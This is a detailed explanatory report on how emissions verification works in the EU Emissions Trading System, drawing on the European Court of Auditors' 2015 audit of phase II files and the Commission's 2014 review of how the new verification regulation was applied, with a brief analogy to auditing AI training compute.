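# Evidence on the quality of verification under the EU Emissions Trading System

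## How emissions are verified in the EU ETS, and why verification quality is hard to observe

The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) is a carbon market for power stations, heavy industry, airlines and shipping companies in the European Economic Area. A company in the system must surrender one allowance for each tonne of CO2 equivalent it emits, and can buy the allowances it lacks or sell those it can spare. The system runs in trading periods called phases: phase I (2005 to 2007), phase II (2008 to 2012), phase III (2013 to 2020) and phase IV (2021 to 2030).

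The EU ETS relies on companies, called operators, to calculate and report their own emissions. An operator has an incentive to underreport, because each tonne it leaves out is one less allowance it has to buy. It must therefore hire a verifier, an accredited private body (or in some countries a certified individual), to check its yearly report before it goes to the public authorities. The quality of these checks matters to the carbon market and to any scheme with the same design, such as one in which accredited auditors would check AI developers' figures for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

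Every participating country reports to the European Commission each year on how it runs the system. In *Technical information* (2025), the Commission used these reports to count 8,704 installations (fixed plants such as power stations, refineries and cement works), 393 aircraft operators and 3,313 shipping companies for 2024. The installations accounted for about 1.03 billion tonnes of verified emissions. Most were small, with 6,186 emitting less than 50,000 tonnes each and only 567 emitting more than 500,000.

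### One plant, one year

A hypothetical cement works emits about 400,000 tonnes of CO2 a year. Before the year starts, its operator must have a monitoring plan approved by the competent authority, the national or regional public body that later receives its emissions reports. The plan sets out how the operator will measure or calculate emissions, including which fuels and raw materials count, which meters measure their quantities, and which factors convert those quantities into tonnes of CO2. Any departure from the plan is an operator non-conformity, even if it doesn't change the reported total.

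The European Commission's *Annual compliance cycle* sets out the deadlines, which are the same every year. The operator monitors its emissions through the calendar year, compiles a report, has a verifier check it and submits it to the competent authority by 31 March of the following year. By 30 September it must surrender allowances to match those emissions. If it falls short, it pays €100, adjusted for inflation, for each missing tonne, and its name is published. Because the full year's data exist only from 1 January, verifiers have to finish their work on thousands of plants in the same three months.

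The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018), known as the Accreditation and Verification Regulation or AVR, prescribes the steps a verifier must follow. Before signing a contract to verify a cement works, for example, the verifier must judge whether it has the competence to do so and how many hours the job will take. It then studies the plant and its monitoring plan, and assesses where the reported figure could be wrong and how likely the operator's own controls are to miss the error. The verifier may also fail to find a material misstatement, which is called detection risk, so it must plan enough testing to bring the overall risk down to an acceptable level.

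The verifier mostly uses ordinary audit methods. It looks for unusual changes from earlier years, traces totals back to the primary data, compares them with outside sources and redoes calculations. It may test samples rather than all the data. It also visits the site to inspect the measuring devices, interview staff and check that the report covers every source of emissions. Under certain conditions it can skip the visit to a simple installation, for instance one that burns a single fuel and takes the quantities from invoices. The verifier usually needs the competent authority's consent to skip a visit, but not for installations emitting less than 25,000 tonnes a year, which made up 4,872 of the 8,704 installations in 2024. Even at these, it may not skip the visit more than two years in a row.

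Suppose the verifier of the cement works finds that the operator left out fuel that emitted 6,000 tonnes of CO2. The verifier must tell the operator, who must correct the report. The verifier then marks the error as resolved in its internal files. Its verification report to the authority has to describe only uncorrected errors. If the operator refuses to make the correction, the verifier must decide whether the misstatement is material, meaning large or important enough to affect how the authority treats the report. For a plant of this size, the AVR sets the threshold at 5% of reported emissions, so here it is roughly 20,000 tonnes. The threshold for the largest plants is 2%. An uncorrected error of 6,000 tonnes could therefore pass, with a description in the verification report, unless the verifier considers it material because of its nature or circumstances.

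A reviewer who took no part in the checks then examines the file, and the verifier issues its opinion. The verifier finds the emissions report satisfactory unless the report contains uncorrected material misstatements, there is too little evidence, or non-conformities leave the figures unclear. A satisfactory opinion gives "reasonable assurance", which the AVR defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance. The verifier gives its verification report to the operator, who sends it with the emissions report to the competent authority.

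Shipping and aviation follow variants of this cycle. Shipping companies have the same deadlines under a separate regulation. Aircraft operators that emit less than 25,000 tonnes a year can submit a report generated automatically by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, and the European Commission then requires no further verification. In 2024, 168 of the 393 aircraft operators qualified as small emitters, so many aviation reports may involve no verifier's judgement.

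### Who hires the verifier and who supervises it

The operator chooses and pays the verifier. According to Germany's emissions trading authority, DEHSt, the operator appoints the verifier and must make sure that the verifier's accreditation covers the plant's activity. Payment by the operator is mostly implicit in the AVR, which presupposes a contract between the two parties and requires it to let the verifier charge for extra time if, among other things, it finds misstatements. This is sensible, because on a fixed fee the verifier would have to work unpaid hours for every error it found. But the clause does not address the larger worry that an operator who dislikes a strict verifier can hire another one the next year. Researchers have tried to measure the effect of client payment in statistical studies and field experiments.

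The law sets rules on independence to counter such pressures. A verifier may not own the operator or belong to it, and it may not verify a report if it helped draft the monitoring plan or build the monitoring system. A lead auditor who has verified the same installation for five years in a row must then take a three-year break from it. This rule applies to the individual auditor, so the firm may keep the client indefinitely, provided that it considers the risk to its impartiality and takes measures against that risk.

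A national accreditation body, separate from the competent authority, supervises verifiers. In Germany, DAkkS accredits firms and DAU certifies individuals. An accreditation lasts at most five years and covers only named activities, so a verifier accredited for glass and cement cannot verify an oil refinery's emissions. Each year the accreditation body visits the verifier's offices, reads a sample of its files and watches some of its staff at work. It may suspend an accreditation, withdraw it or narrow its scope. It must suspend or narrow the accreditation after a serious breach or persistent and repeated failures, and must withdraw it if it finds that the verifier deliberately concealed information. Countries reported three such sanctions for 2024.

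The accreditation body, which can sanction a verifier, is therefore separate from the competent authority, which reads the verified reports, so the AVR requires them to exchange information. Competent authorities must tell the accreditation body each year what they found when checking reports, including any breach of the AVR by a verifier (a "non-conformity"). The accreditation body must treat evidence of a breach as a complaint and respond within three months. Because verifiers can work across borders on one accreditation, the response may have to come from another country. A poor verification leads to a sanction only if an authority notices it, documents it and reports it to the right accreditation body, and that body agrees that the verification was poor. If any of these steps fails, the outcome looks much the same as in a year with no poor verifications.

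Looser guidelines governed verification in phase II. The first version of the AVR, Regulation 600/2012, came into force in 2012. The main change was in legal force, since a regulation binds directly in every member state. The present text replaced that version for emissions from 2019 onwards. DEHSt credits the present text with harmonising verification and the accreditation of verifiers throughout the EU, placing accreditation within the general European rules for accreditation bodies, and regulating the exchange of information just described. Findings about phase II therefore concern verifiers who worked under weaker rules, and do not necessarily apply today. The rules have also continued to change. The five-year limit for lead auditors at installations counts only verifications from 1 January 2021, so it could not require any lead auditor to leave an installation before 2026.

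### Three things called quality

People who ask about the quality of verification may mean any of three questions, and much confusion comes from using evidence on one to answer another.

The most natural question is whether the reports that verifiers pass still contain material misstatements. This can be measured by counting either wrong reports or missing tonnes, and the two counts could give very different results. Installations that emit less than 50,000 tonnes a year file 71% of all installation reports, but they could have produced at most 309 million of the 1,033 million tonnes that installations emitted in 2024. A survey might find errors in a great many reports but hardly any missing tonnes, while one bad report from a large power station could omit more than all of those reports combined.

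Verification quality can also refer to conduct, meaning whether verifiers follow the rules on visiting the site, tracing the data, documenting their judgements and staying independent of the client. Good conduct should make accurate reports more likely, but a verifier who follows every rule will still occasionally approve a wrong report, because the assurance is not absolute. Conversely, a careless verifier may skip half the checks at a plant whose figures happen to be right, without harming the market that year.

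Sanctioning is a separate question of whether a verifier that breaks the rules loses all or part of its accreditation. If an accreditation body suspends nobody, its verifiers may be excellent or it may be failing to look for violations, and the number of suspensions does not show which.

### What a count of errors leaves open

Accuracy ultimately matters most to the market, and it is the hardest of the three to observe. If all goes smoothly, the competent authority receives a report and a satisfactory opinion for the invented cement works. It would receive the same two documents whether the operator made no mistakes, the verifier caught every mistake and had it corrected, or the verifier missed them all. The authority can ask for the verifier's internal files, which should distinguish the second case from the other two. They will not distinguish the first from the third, because the file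 contains no findings in either case.

The obvious remedy is to count the errors that do come to light. Such a count is a product of four quantities:

recorded errors = reports × share with a material error × chance of detection × chance of being recorded

In this formula, the chance of detection applies only to reports that are wrong, and the chance of being recorded applies only to errors that someone has detected. The formula ignores false alarms. A statistic gives the left-hand side, and the number of reports is usually known, which leaves three unknowns in one equation. A hypothetical example with two countries shows how misleading the count can be.

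| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Reports with a material error | 100 (1%) | 500 (5%) |
| Errors detected | 80 (80%) | 50 (10%) |
| Errors on record | 80 (all) | 25 (half) |
| Errors nobody detected | 20 | 450 |

Country B has fewer than a third as many recorded errors as country A, but five times as many wrong reports and more than twenty times as many undetected ones. Its 25 recorded errors show that at least 0.25% of its reports were wrong, but they put no upper limit on the true share.

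Comparisons over time have the same problem. Suppose that country B hires more inspectors, so that detection rises from 10% to 40%, and that operators respond by taking more care, so that the share of wrong reports falls from 5% to 3%. Recorded errors rise from 25 to 60, which would make the reform look like a failure even though fewer reports are wrong. The error rate also depends on the detection rate, because operators who expect errors to be detected have reason to make fewer of them.

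Similar error counts can also have nearly opposite meanings, depending on who found the errors. If verifiers found them before passing a report, a high count may reflect good verification or poor reporting by operators. A high count of errors that an authority found in reports already passed suggests poor verification or a diligent authority. Errors corrected during verification are the least likely to appear in published figures, because the AVR requires verifiers to log them only in their internal files. For those errors, the last term of the formula is close to zero in the public record, so verification could be preventing a great deal of misreporting while leaving almost no trace of it.

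Each kind of evidence bears on a different part of the formula. An outside audit of verifiers' files, such as the one the European Court of Auditors (the EU's external auditor) carried out for 2008 to 2012, can show whether verifiers did the checks that lead to detection. This helps in judging the chance of detection, but reveals little about the share of wrong reports unless the auditors also redo the figures. Interviews with the people who run the system, which a Commission review of the 2013/14 cycle drew on, can suggest why detected problems do or do not reach the record. National returns provide the product on the left-hand side, but not the three unknowns separately. Authorities come closest to measuring the share of reports with a material error when they recheck reports that verifiers have passed, provided that they choose the reports at random and check thoroughly enough to find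 what the verifier missed. Researchers can also look for statistical signs of misreporting in the data, which provide indirect evidence on that share. In field experiments, they can estimate both the error share and the chance of detection, at least in the setting studied, because they can change how verifiers are chosen or paid and measure the true figure separately.

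## What the European Court of Auditors found in the verification files of 2008 to 2012

In July 2015 the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, published Special Report 6/2015, *The integrity and implementation of the EU ETS*, on how well the European Commission and the member states had managed the system. *Integrita a uplatňovanie systému EU ETS* (2015) is the official Slovak edition. Much of the report deals with fraud, market supervision and the registry in which companies hold their allowances. The auditors also looked at how countries ran the system in phase II, and concluded that competent authorities had not adequately checked verifiers' work and that loose rules had reduced the assurance verification gave.

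### 150 installations, examined on paper

The European Court of Auditors picked seven countries by the volume and type of their emissions, according to *EU Emissions Trading System* (2015), the press release that accompanied its report. Its auditors visited the competent authorities of Germany, France, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom, and obtained written evidence from Greece and Spain. They then tested the documents that authorities in all seven countries held on 150 installations. They did not visit the installations, because the Court had no right of access to them.

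The European Court of Auditors did not re-measure any plant's emissions, so it gives no estimate of how many verified totals were wrong or how many tonnes were missing from them. If the auditors had re-measured 150 plants chosen at random and found no material misstatement, they could have said with 95% confidence that fewer than about 2% of reports contained one, but a review of documents does not support such a conclusion.

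An authority's file might also contain very little about the checks behind the verifier's conclusion. The authority received the verification report, which gave that conclusion, but the verifier did not have to share its more detailed internal report.

The Court does not explain how it chose the 150 installations. Unless it chose them at random, patterns in their files cannot be generalised to a whole country, let alone the whole system. The sample was also small, at about 1.4% of the more than 11,000 installations in the system, or roughly 21 per country (20 in France). Even a random sample of this size would give imprecise estimates. If 11 of 20 randomly chosen French files had a certain defect, the true share in France could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 77%.

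The Court gave no percentages for its findings on verification, writing instead that something happened in "most" countries or in "many" cases. It did give a percentage for the use of international carbon credits, finding that operators had exceeded their limits in 6% of the 150 cases. Because the Court chose countries by volume, it also left out the smaller member states, whose authorities may have had less experience, or may have known their few plants better. The files can establish only that certain practices occurred, and sometimes that they occurred in several countries.

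### What verifiers reported and what they left out

Phase II had no common template for the verification report. Countries developed many different formats, and the Court found that these did not always show clearly what the verifier had found and concluded. In France, the content of the statement varied between verifiers. This made it hard for an authority to compare verifiers, since two reports might differ because of the plants, the verifiers' diligence or the format.

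Standard forms solved only part of the problem. Germany had a highly automated electronic system that clearly showed the verifier's results and opinion, but not the methods used or the work done. The verifier's section had no text fields for recommending improvements or following up the previous year's findings. Italian law also prescribed templates, but Italian verifiers mostly reported nothing in them.

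Some of the weakness arose before verification, in the monitoring plans. A verifier who checks figures against a poor plan can give a satisfactory opinion on poor figures. In Poland, local authorities approved plans after an administrative check of their basic elements, without confirming that the plans matched the plants. In Spain, Italy and Greece, plans for phase II were up to two years late, and authorities formally approved some of them only in 2010. Verifiers at the plants with those late approvals would have had no approved phase II plan to check against in the first two years.

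In most of the seven countries, the Court found cases in which a verifier reported the same problem year after year without adequately explaining the reasons or what anyone had done about it. These problems included operators not using a required value in their calculations, not adjusting their meters or scales at the required intervals, or sending samples to a laboratory without the right accreditation. In most of the countries, the auditors could not obtain evidence that the authority had acted on such repeated findings. The Polish authority, for example, cross-checked reported emissions in a database but did not follow up the findings in verifiers' opinions.

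These are mostly operator non-conformities, and a scale that nobody has recalibrated may still be accurate. But small errors of this kind add up if they persist. Suppose that the hypothetical cement works described earlier uses a scale that has drifted, so that it reports 1% too little. It omits 4,000 tonnes a year, which is well below today's materiality threshold of 5%, and 20,000 tonnes over the five years of phase II. Allowances cost about €22 at the start of the phase and €5 at the end, so the omission would have been worth about €88,000 a year to the operator at first and €20,000 later. (A scale that drifted the other way would have cost it the same amounts.)

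A recurring finding is partly to the verifier's credit, because the verifier noticed the fault and recorded it. The failure came afterwards, when the operator did not correct the fault and the authority did not insist on a correction. But if authorities habitually ignore findings, verifiers have less reason to report them, since repeating a criticism every year may annoy the client and gains the verifier nothing. The Court did not test whether verifiers reasoned this way.

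Many verifiers made no remarks in their reports. The auditors found such cases in most of the seven countries, including at large, complex plants and at plants whose operators had fairly little experience of monitoring emissions. It is unlikely that verifiers found nothing to remark on at so many complex plants, though some operators may have corrected every error before the verifier signed.

The Court noted that verifiers reported no findings in most Italian cases but reported some in most UK cases. British verifiers may have been better, but British operators may also have made more mistakes, or their verifiers may have listed minor points that Italian verifiers resolved informally without reporting them. In the UK, an independent body accredited verifiers, whereas in Italy the competent authority approved them and then did not regularly assess their work. This is consistent with the view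 that supervision makes verifiers report more, but the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm it.

The French evidence is more informative because it compares verifiers' statements to the authority with their own files. Some French verifiers never reported any issue in their statements, even when their internal verification reports contained findings, so the authority had no record of those findings. The Court does not say how many verifiers did this, how serious the findings were, or whether operators had already corrected them, in which case the omission might have been harmless.

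### An Italian plant that changed its verifier

One case in the Court's report illustrates the worry that an operator can replace a strict verifier with a lenient one. A verifier at an Italian plant reported many findings for three years. The file did not show whether or how the operator had resolved them all, or whether the authority had intervened. For the 2010 reporting year, the operator hired a new verifier, which reported no findings.

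The sequence suggests that the operator replaced its verifier because the verifier had made many findings. The operator was free to choose among the 23 verifiers that the Italian authority had approved. The new verifier could see from its predecessor's replacement that it might also be replaced if it made many findings. If the problems still existed in 2010, the new verifier either missed them or chose not to report them.

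But the operator may have corrected its monitoring after three years of criticism, and a file that omitted the outcome of the earlier findings might also have omitted this correction. The operator could also have changed verifiers because the first was unusually fussy or had raised its price.

The blank report itself is weak evidence of a bad motive, because blank reports were normal in Italy. The Court says only that verifiers reported no findings in most cases, but if four in five Italian verifiers would have reported none at this plant, the effect can be estimated. An operator that looked for a lenient verifier would almost certainly have received a blank report. An operator that changed verifiers to save money, and picked the new one at random, would have received one four times out of five. The blank report would then be only about 1.25 times as likely if the operator wanted leniency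 as if it wanted to save money.

The timing of the change may be more informative, but the Court does not report how often Italian operators changed verifiers after a report without findings, which would be needed for comparison. It also presents the plant as a single example and does not say whether the auditors saw others like it. The case therefore does not establish why the operator changed verifiers or whether the plant's reported emissions were too low.

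The authority received the reports of both verifiers. Anyone who compared them would have noticed that the 2010 report, by a new verifier, no longer included a long list of problems that the previous verifier had reported the year before. The authority could then have asked both verifiers for their internal reports, which might have shown whether the second verifier had checked the points raised by the first, and what it had concluded.

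### Why nobody checked the verifiers

None of the seven competent authorities specifically checked the quality and content of verification reports. The phase II guidelines allowed them to request verifiers' internal reports and use these to evaluate the verifiers' work, but none did. The Court found that the authorities relied heavily on verifiers for assurance about emissions reports, and considered the accreditation bodies responsible for the quality of verification. This is the Court's firmest finding on verification. It concerns what the authorities did, and the Court obtained evidence on all seven, so it doesn't depend on how the auditors chose the 150 installations.

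The competent authorities assumed that judging verifiers was the accreditation bodies' job, but those bodies could not see how verifiers performed from one plant to the next. Only the authorities had direct and full access to the verified emissions reports. An accreditation body could examine a verifier's procedures and staff, yet it might never learn that the verifier had passed, say, forty refineries and steelworks in a row without a single finding.

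The bodies that received the verification reports and those that supervised the verifiers could have closed this gap by talking to each other. The Court found that in Germany, Poland and the United Kingdom they did not cooperate enough and did not regularly exchange information on the completeness and quality of the reports. This was true in the United Kingdom even though verifiers there mostly did report findings, so the number of findings should not be treated as a measure of the whole system.

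In Italy, the competent authority approved verifiers itself, without a separate accreditation body. It drew up a list of 23 verifiers but did not regularly assess their quality.

The Court attributed these failures partly to the law. The ETS Directive set minimum requirements for a verifier's competence, and the guidelines defined "verifier" and "accreditation", but neither clearly stated how countries should accredit verifiers or control the quality of their work. No rule required competent authorities to take part in checking verifiers. Countries had wide discretion, and operators faced different requirements depending on where their plants were.

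The rules on independence were also weak. None of the countries required verifiers to rotate. In France and Poland, the Court found verifiers that had helped to draw up the monitoring plan for an installation whose emissions they verified, or had done other related work such as inspecting installations for the competent authority. A verifier that helped write a plan will find it hard to report that the plan is bad. Compulsory rotation addresses a different risk, that a verifier grows too comfortable with a long-standing client. It would not have stopped the Italian operator from replacing its verifier, and might have given it an excuse to do so.

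Authorities could have assessed the quality of verification indirectly by inspecting plants and comparing what they saw with the verified reports, but no EU rule required them to. Of the five countries the auditors visited, only the United Kingdom carried out site checks specifically for the EU ETS, and it reduced them from about 5% of installations in 2008 to about 1% in 2012. In the other four countries, officials often visited the same plants to enforce other environmental laws but did not look at emissions trading. In Germany and Spain, regional officials occasionally accompanied verifiers on their visits.

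National reporting was also incomplete. Italy did not submit its yearly EU ETS reports for 2010, 2011 or 2012, and France submitted its 2012 report only after the Court asked for it. The Commission never published the annual summary that the Directive required during phase II. A low number of recorded verification failures in those years would therefore have been weak evidence that verification was working well.

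### What the Commission and the Council replied

The European Court of Auditors recommended that member states set up coherent control frameworks, including inspections, and that competent authorities and accreditation bodies coordinate better and exchange more information. It asked the Commission to consider whether the rules needed further changes and to require authorities to improve their enforcement. Carbon Pulse, a carbon market news service, reported that the Commission accepted most of the report's recommendations. The Commission accepted those on verification, but its replies, printed with the report, show that it disagreed with some of the reasoning behind them.

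The AVR had already addressed several of the criticisms. It came into force with a new regulation on monitoring and reporting, which applied to emissions from 1 January 2013, according to the European Commission's *Fourth ETS MRAV* (2016). The table compares the main criticisms with the Commission's replies and the rules that followed phase II.

| Criticism of phase II | Commission's reply | Later rules |
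|---|---|---|
| No common template for verification reports | The law of the time did not allow one | Set content and a common template from phase III |
| Findings recurred without follow-up | Agreed that evaluation of findings was lacking | Operators must send authorities an improvement report for approval |
| Verifiers reported nothing, or omitted what their internal reports contained | Supervision should uncover both | Accreditation bodies must supervise verifiers continuously |
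| Authorities did not check verifiers' work | No law explicitly required it, and repeating the whole verification would be counterproductive | Authorities must pass on what they find when they check reports |
| Authorities and accreditation bodies cooperated too little | Coordination matters but must respect each body's role | The present AVR requires a yearly exchange of information |
| Verifiers helped write monitoring plans | This is a conflict of interest | The AVR forbids it |
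| No rotation of verifiers | No specific reply | A limit on lead auditors counts installation verifications only from 2021 |
| Few site inspections by authorities | Authorities should decide where checks are most productive | The Commission defended the absence of a requirement |

The new template is the most concrete of these improvements. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 600/2012* (European Commission, 2012), the first version of the AVR, requires every verification report to include at least one of a fixed set of conclusions, such as that the emissions report is satisfactory. The European Commission (2022) has since issued guidance on how verifiers should complete each section of the current templates. A common template makes reports easier to compare and omissions easier to notice, but it cannot make verifiers check more thoroughly. The Italian reports of phase II followed standard templates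 and still generally lacked findings.

The Commission relied on the accreditation bodies to deal with verifiers that report too little. It mentioned two patterns that the Court had found: a mismatch between a verifier's internal documents and the report it issues, and a verifier that never reports a non-conformity or recommendation. Accreditation bodies can see the mismatch in the verifier's files, which they read. To notice the second pattern, they would have to read a fair number of the verifier's reports from different plants or hear about it from a competent authority. This remedy therefore depends partly on the cooperation that the Court had found inadequate in Germany, Poland and the UK.

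The Commission and the Court disagreed more openly about what competent authorities should do. In the Commission's view, verifiers are the most competent at verification, accreditation bodies are competent to judge verifiers, and authorities run the system as a whole. It argued that if authorities repeated the verifiers' work, they would add costs and make this division of labour pointless. That is a fair objection to rechecking every report in full, which the Court had not recommended. An authority can learn something about verifiers from a sample. Inspecting 5% of the 11,000 installations, the share the UK inspected in 2008, would mean about 550 visits a year.

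The Commission also cited the very high compliance rate, which the Court put at 99%, as evidence that the penalty of €100 per missing tonne works. This rate measures whether operators surrendered enough allowances to match their verified emissions. If an operator omits 10,000 tonnes and its verifier doesn't notice, the operator surrenders 10,000 allowances too few and still counts as compliant. A 99% compliance rate is therefore possible even if verification is poor.

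The member states' governments responded in October 2015 in the Council of the European Union's *Special Report No 06/2015 from the European Court of Auditors* (2015). They welcomed the audit and noted that the rules on verification and accreditation had become stricter and more uniform since phase II, which "should lead to improved implementation during phase 3". They also acknowledged that it was important for authorities to cooperate and exchange information. They did not discuss blank reports, verifiers' internal files or site inspections.

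The Council was making a forecast when it wrote "should". By the time the Court published its report, verifiers had completed two yearly cycles under the AVR, for emissions in 2013 and 2014, but the audit had covered verification only up to 2012. The Court had shown that practice was poor under the old rules, and the Commission and the Council had pointed out that the rules were now better. None of the three offered evidence on whether verifiers and authorities had changed their practice. The Commission's review of the 2013/14 cycle was the first to examine that question.

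The European Court of Auditors audited the EU ETS again in Special Report 18/2020, but that audit covered the free allocation of allowances. The Court does not appear to have repeated its review of verification documents, so there is no second set of files from phase III or IV to compare with the 150 from phase II.

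## What the Commission's review of the 2013/14 cycle found

The European Commission hired two consultancies, Ecofys and Ricardo-AEA, to examine how countries applied the AVR in its first yearly cycle, in which verifiers checked 2013 emissions and operators submitted their reports in 2014. In *Fourth ETS MRAV Compliance Review* (MRAV stands for monitoring, reporting, accreditation and verification), Larkin, Sachweh and colleagues (2015) found clear improvements, above all in accreditation, and less variation between countries. They also warned that smooth procedures do not always produce accurate figures.

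### Interviews in 31 countries

The review covers 31 countries, namely the 28 EU members of the time plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Its glossary also gives a total of 30, because the draft left out Italy. The final version includes Italy in its tables of authorities, fines and interviews, so 31 is the right number, although some counts still add up to 30.

The consultants interviewed competent authorities, accreditation bodies and verifiers. Their draft questionnaire had 193 questions. Some were open, while others had predefined answers that only the interviewer could see, to avoid steering the respondent. The team visited 14 countries, mainly those with large emissions or problems in earlier reviews, and interviewed the other 17 by telephone or video, although one country would answer only in writing.

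The interviews began in May 2014, less than two months after the deadline for emissions reports. Many authorities were still reading those reports and could not yet say what problems they would find.

Larkin and colleagues also examined documents on 150 installations and aircraft operators, about five per country, to confirm what respondents had told them about matters such as templates and completeness. They concentrated on steel, nitric acid, bulk organic chemicals, ceramics and aviation, and acknowledged that the selection was not statistically significant. They read the permit, monitoring plan, emissions report and verification report for each installation, but only the monitoring plan and emissions report for each aircraft operator, so the aviation files contained nothing written by the verifier. None of these documents includes the meter readings and invoices that would show whether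 a reported total was right.

### What changed for verifiers

Accreditation changed the most. By the time of the review, 27 countries had an accreditation body for the EU ETS, and the other four relied on verifiers accredited abroad. Countries that had previously approved verifiers in some other way had switched to accreditation. As a result of the new competence tests, at least three verifiers accredited for phase II either failed to obtain accreditation for phase III or obtained it for fewer activities.

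However, the accreditation bodies had to accredit verifiers before watching them carry out a verification, although they are supposed to do the reverse. Verifiers do much of their work between January and March, but they needed accreditation by December 2013 to work on that year's reports. One country made the certificate conditional on passing the later observation. Elsewhere, an accreditation body suspended a verifier that kept postponing its observed verification and never carried it out. In that first season, a verifier could have passed many reports before anyone had seen it work under the new rules.

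The independent review of the verifier's file was less new. Verifiers from 21 countries told Larkin and colleagues that they had done such reviews before the AVR required them, so the rule can only have changed practice in about a third of the countries. Verifiers from seven countries said that their overall process had not changed at all. The AVR seems to have brought weaker countries closer to what the others were already doing, which is a real gain but a much smaller one than the length of the new rules might suggest.

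Verification reports became more uniform. At least 11 countries used the Commission's template, and four said they had their own format. But many authorities found that verifiers confused the template's categories, which include misstatements, operator non-conformities and recommendations for improvement. If one verifier lists a missing fuel as a misstatement and another lists it as a recommendation, a count of misstatements will include only the first.

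The interviews also contain some evidence of commercial pressure. Ten verifiers had charged for extra time, which their contracts must allow. Six said they would not feel able to charge more, mainly because of strong competition and because some operators would refuse to pay. A verifier who does not feel able to charge for extra hours must either work them unpaid or not work them.

These six were a minority of the about 33 verifiers who answered, and verifiers have a commercial interest in complaining about low prices. But accreditation bodies are supposed to stop firms from undercutting other verifiers by planning too few hours, and the bodies differed considerably in how they judged whether a verifier had planned enough. The consultants recommended that the bodies agree on what counts as enough time.

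### Errors that got through

Larkin and colleagues wrote that some errors still occurred during the verification cycle, and that certain non-conformities should have been found and resolved earlier. They called this a cause for concern, but did not say how many reports were wrong or how many tonnes of emissions were missing.

The main evidence came from improvement reports, in which operators tell the authority how they will deal with the verifier's outstanding findings and recommendations. About half of the authorities had read some of these reports. These authorities said verifiers most often recommended better procedures, such as a better assessment of where errors could arise. Eight authorities mentioned small sources of emissions, such as diesel generators, that the monitoring plan had left out.

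In at least four countries, verifiers found faults in monitoring plans that the authority had missed when it approved the plans. This reflects partly well on the verifiers, since they corrected the authority's mistakes. But the consultants complained that operators should have fixed as many of these faults as possible before the verifier signed. They did not say how often faults remained because the verifier had not insisted on fixing them and how often because there was no time.

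Inspections gave some indication of what verifiers might have missed. Authorities in six countries said inspectors had found missing sources, mostly minor ones such as back-up fuels, and three others mentioned measuring equipment that did not match the monitoring plan. A verifier who visited such a plant should have noticed the same problems. But the review does not record whether the inspector came before or after the verifier, or whether the verifier had already reported the fault.

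There is clearer evidence that some verifiers broke the rules. According to Commission guidance, they had to visit every installation for the 2013 reports. Authorities in a few countries said that verifiers had skipped visits to offshore platforms or to simple plants with low emissions, though the authorities may have agreed to this. In another country, the authority found that a verifier had carried out two verifications for activities outside its accreditation.

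When the consultants asked verifiers whether misstatements and operator non-conformities were now being corrected more actively, 14 of 28 said yes, eight said it was too early to tell and six had noticed no change.

### How closely authorities read the reports

Nine countries (ten in another passage of the review) had no formal procedure for reviewing emissions reports. Their officials reviewed reports without written steps, so the result depended on who did the work and could change when that person left.

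Authorities in 23 of the 31 countries checked every report for consistency. At least six checked fewer than half of the reports, or none. Those that checked none cited a lack of resources or their trust in verifiers. The second reason is circular, because an authority that does not read verifiers' work has little basis for trusting it. The Court of Auditors had criticised the same reliance on verifiers in phase II.

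Even checking every report may detect few errors. Larkin and colleagues reported that 20 authorities compared the emissions report with the verification report and 17 compared it with the monitoring plan, but only three used other sources such as inspection data. Comparing documents can reveal a wrong factor or a missing section. But if the operator of the hypothetical cement works leaves a fuel out of both its monitoring plan and its emissions report, and the verifier overlooks the omission, the three documents will be consistent and the authority will find nothing wrong when it compares them.

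### From the authority to the accreditation body

In 2013/14, the AVR required verifiers, accreditation bodies and authorities to exchange information. The table shows the main messages for that cycle and how many reached their recipients.

| Message | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier tells its accreditation body which verifications it plans | 15 November | 15 bodies heard from all their verifiers, 8 from more than half, 4 from fewer or none |
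| Accreditation body sends the authority a work programme | 31 December | 22 bodies sent one, and 18 countries found it sufficient |
| Accreditation body sends the authority a management report on its activities | 1 June | 19 countries had received one, and 16 found it sufficient |
| Authority tells the accreditation body what it found out about verifiers | At least once a year | 2 countries had reported serious problems, 8 had found problems but not reported them, 18 had found none |

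The work programme should list the verifiers that will work in an authority's country, and where and when. It was often incomplete because operators hired their verifiers after the November deadline. Verifiers usually sent their accreditation body an update, but the body did not always pass it on, and the AVR did not require this. Some authorities also wanted the management report to include more, such as the results of supervision and a list of verifiers' unresolved non-conformities. The accreditation bodies had left out some information because they considered it confidential.

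The last row matters most for the quality of verification. Ten countries had found a problem with a verifier, but only two had told the accreditation body. The other eight said they had only just discovered the problem, needed to investigate it further or lacked the staff. According to the executive summary, these eight intended to report it later.

Some authorities were reluctant to complain about a verifier until they had documented the case well. Some delay is reasonable, since a verifier can lose its accreditation over a complaint. But if every authority waits for a strong case, the accreditation body never hears about a verifier that makes many small mistakes, so it cannot act on repeated failures as the AVR requires it to. Four countries said that they compiled minor findings for the accreditation body or planned to.

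Larkin and colleagues concluded that the process for identifying and reporting problems with verifiers worked well overall, provided that authorities reviewed reports effectively and on time. Their findings about those reviews make this a large proviso. Eighteen countries reported no problems, but some had not finished reviewing the reports, and others may not have reviewed them closely enough to find any. Larkin and colleagues also don't say how the accreditation bodies responded to the two countries that reported serious problems, so their review cannot show whether a report from an authority leads to better verification.

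Contact between the two sides had probably improved since phase II, when the Court of Auditors found too little of it. Respondents in 24 countries (20 according to the executive summary) called the exchange of information effective, citing telephone calls, joint workshops and shared technical committees. Officials who know each other will find it easier to raise problems, but these contacts are not evidence that they did so.

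### When the verifier comes from abroad

Suppose a verifier accredited in country A checks the cement works in country B and overlooks a fuel. Several things must happen before country A's accreditation body can act, and the interviews suggest how each could fail.

1. Someone in country B notices the missing fuel. An inspector at the plant is more likely to do so than an official who compares documents. But in three countries, the inspectors who covered the EU ETS alongside other permits did not have to report their findings to the EU ETS authority.
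2. The authority realises that the verifier made a mistake as well as the operator. It may need the verifier's internal files to find out whether the verifier missed the fuel or had a reason to exclude it.
3. The case reaches the office that deals with accreditation. Poland had 275 competent authorities and Slovakia had 73. Three countries with several authorities had not clearly named one as the contact point for accreditation, as the AVR required.
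4. That office sends the evidence to country A's accreditation body. One country thought that this duty did not apply to it, because it relied on foreign accreditation bodies.
5. The accreditation body in country A investigates. It may ask its counterpart in country B to observe the verifier on its behalf, but some countries have no such counterpart.
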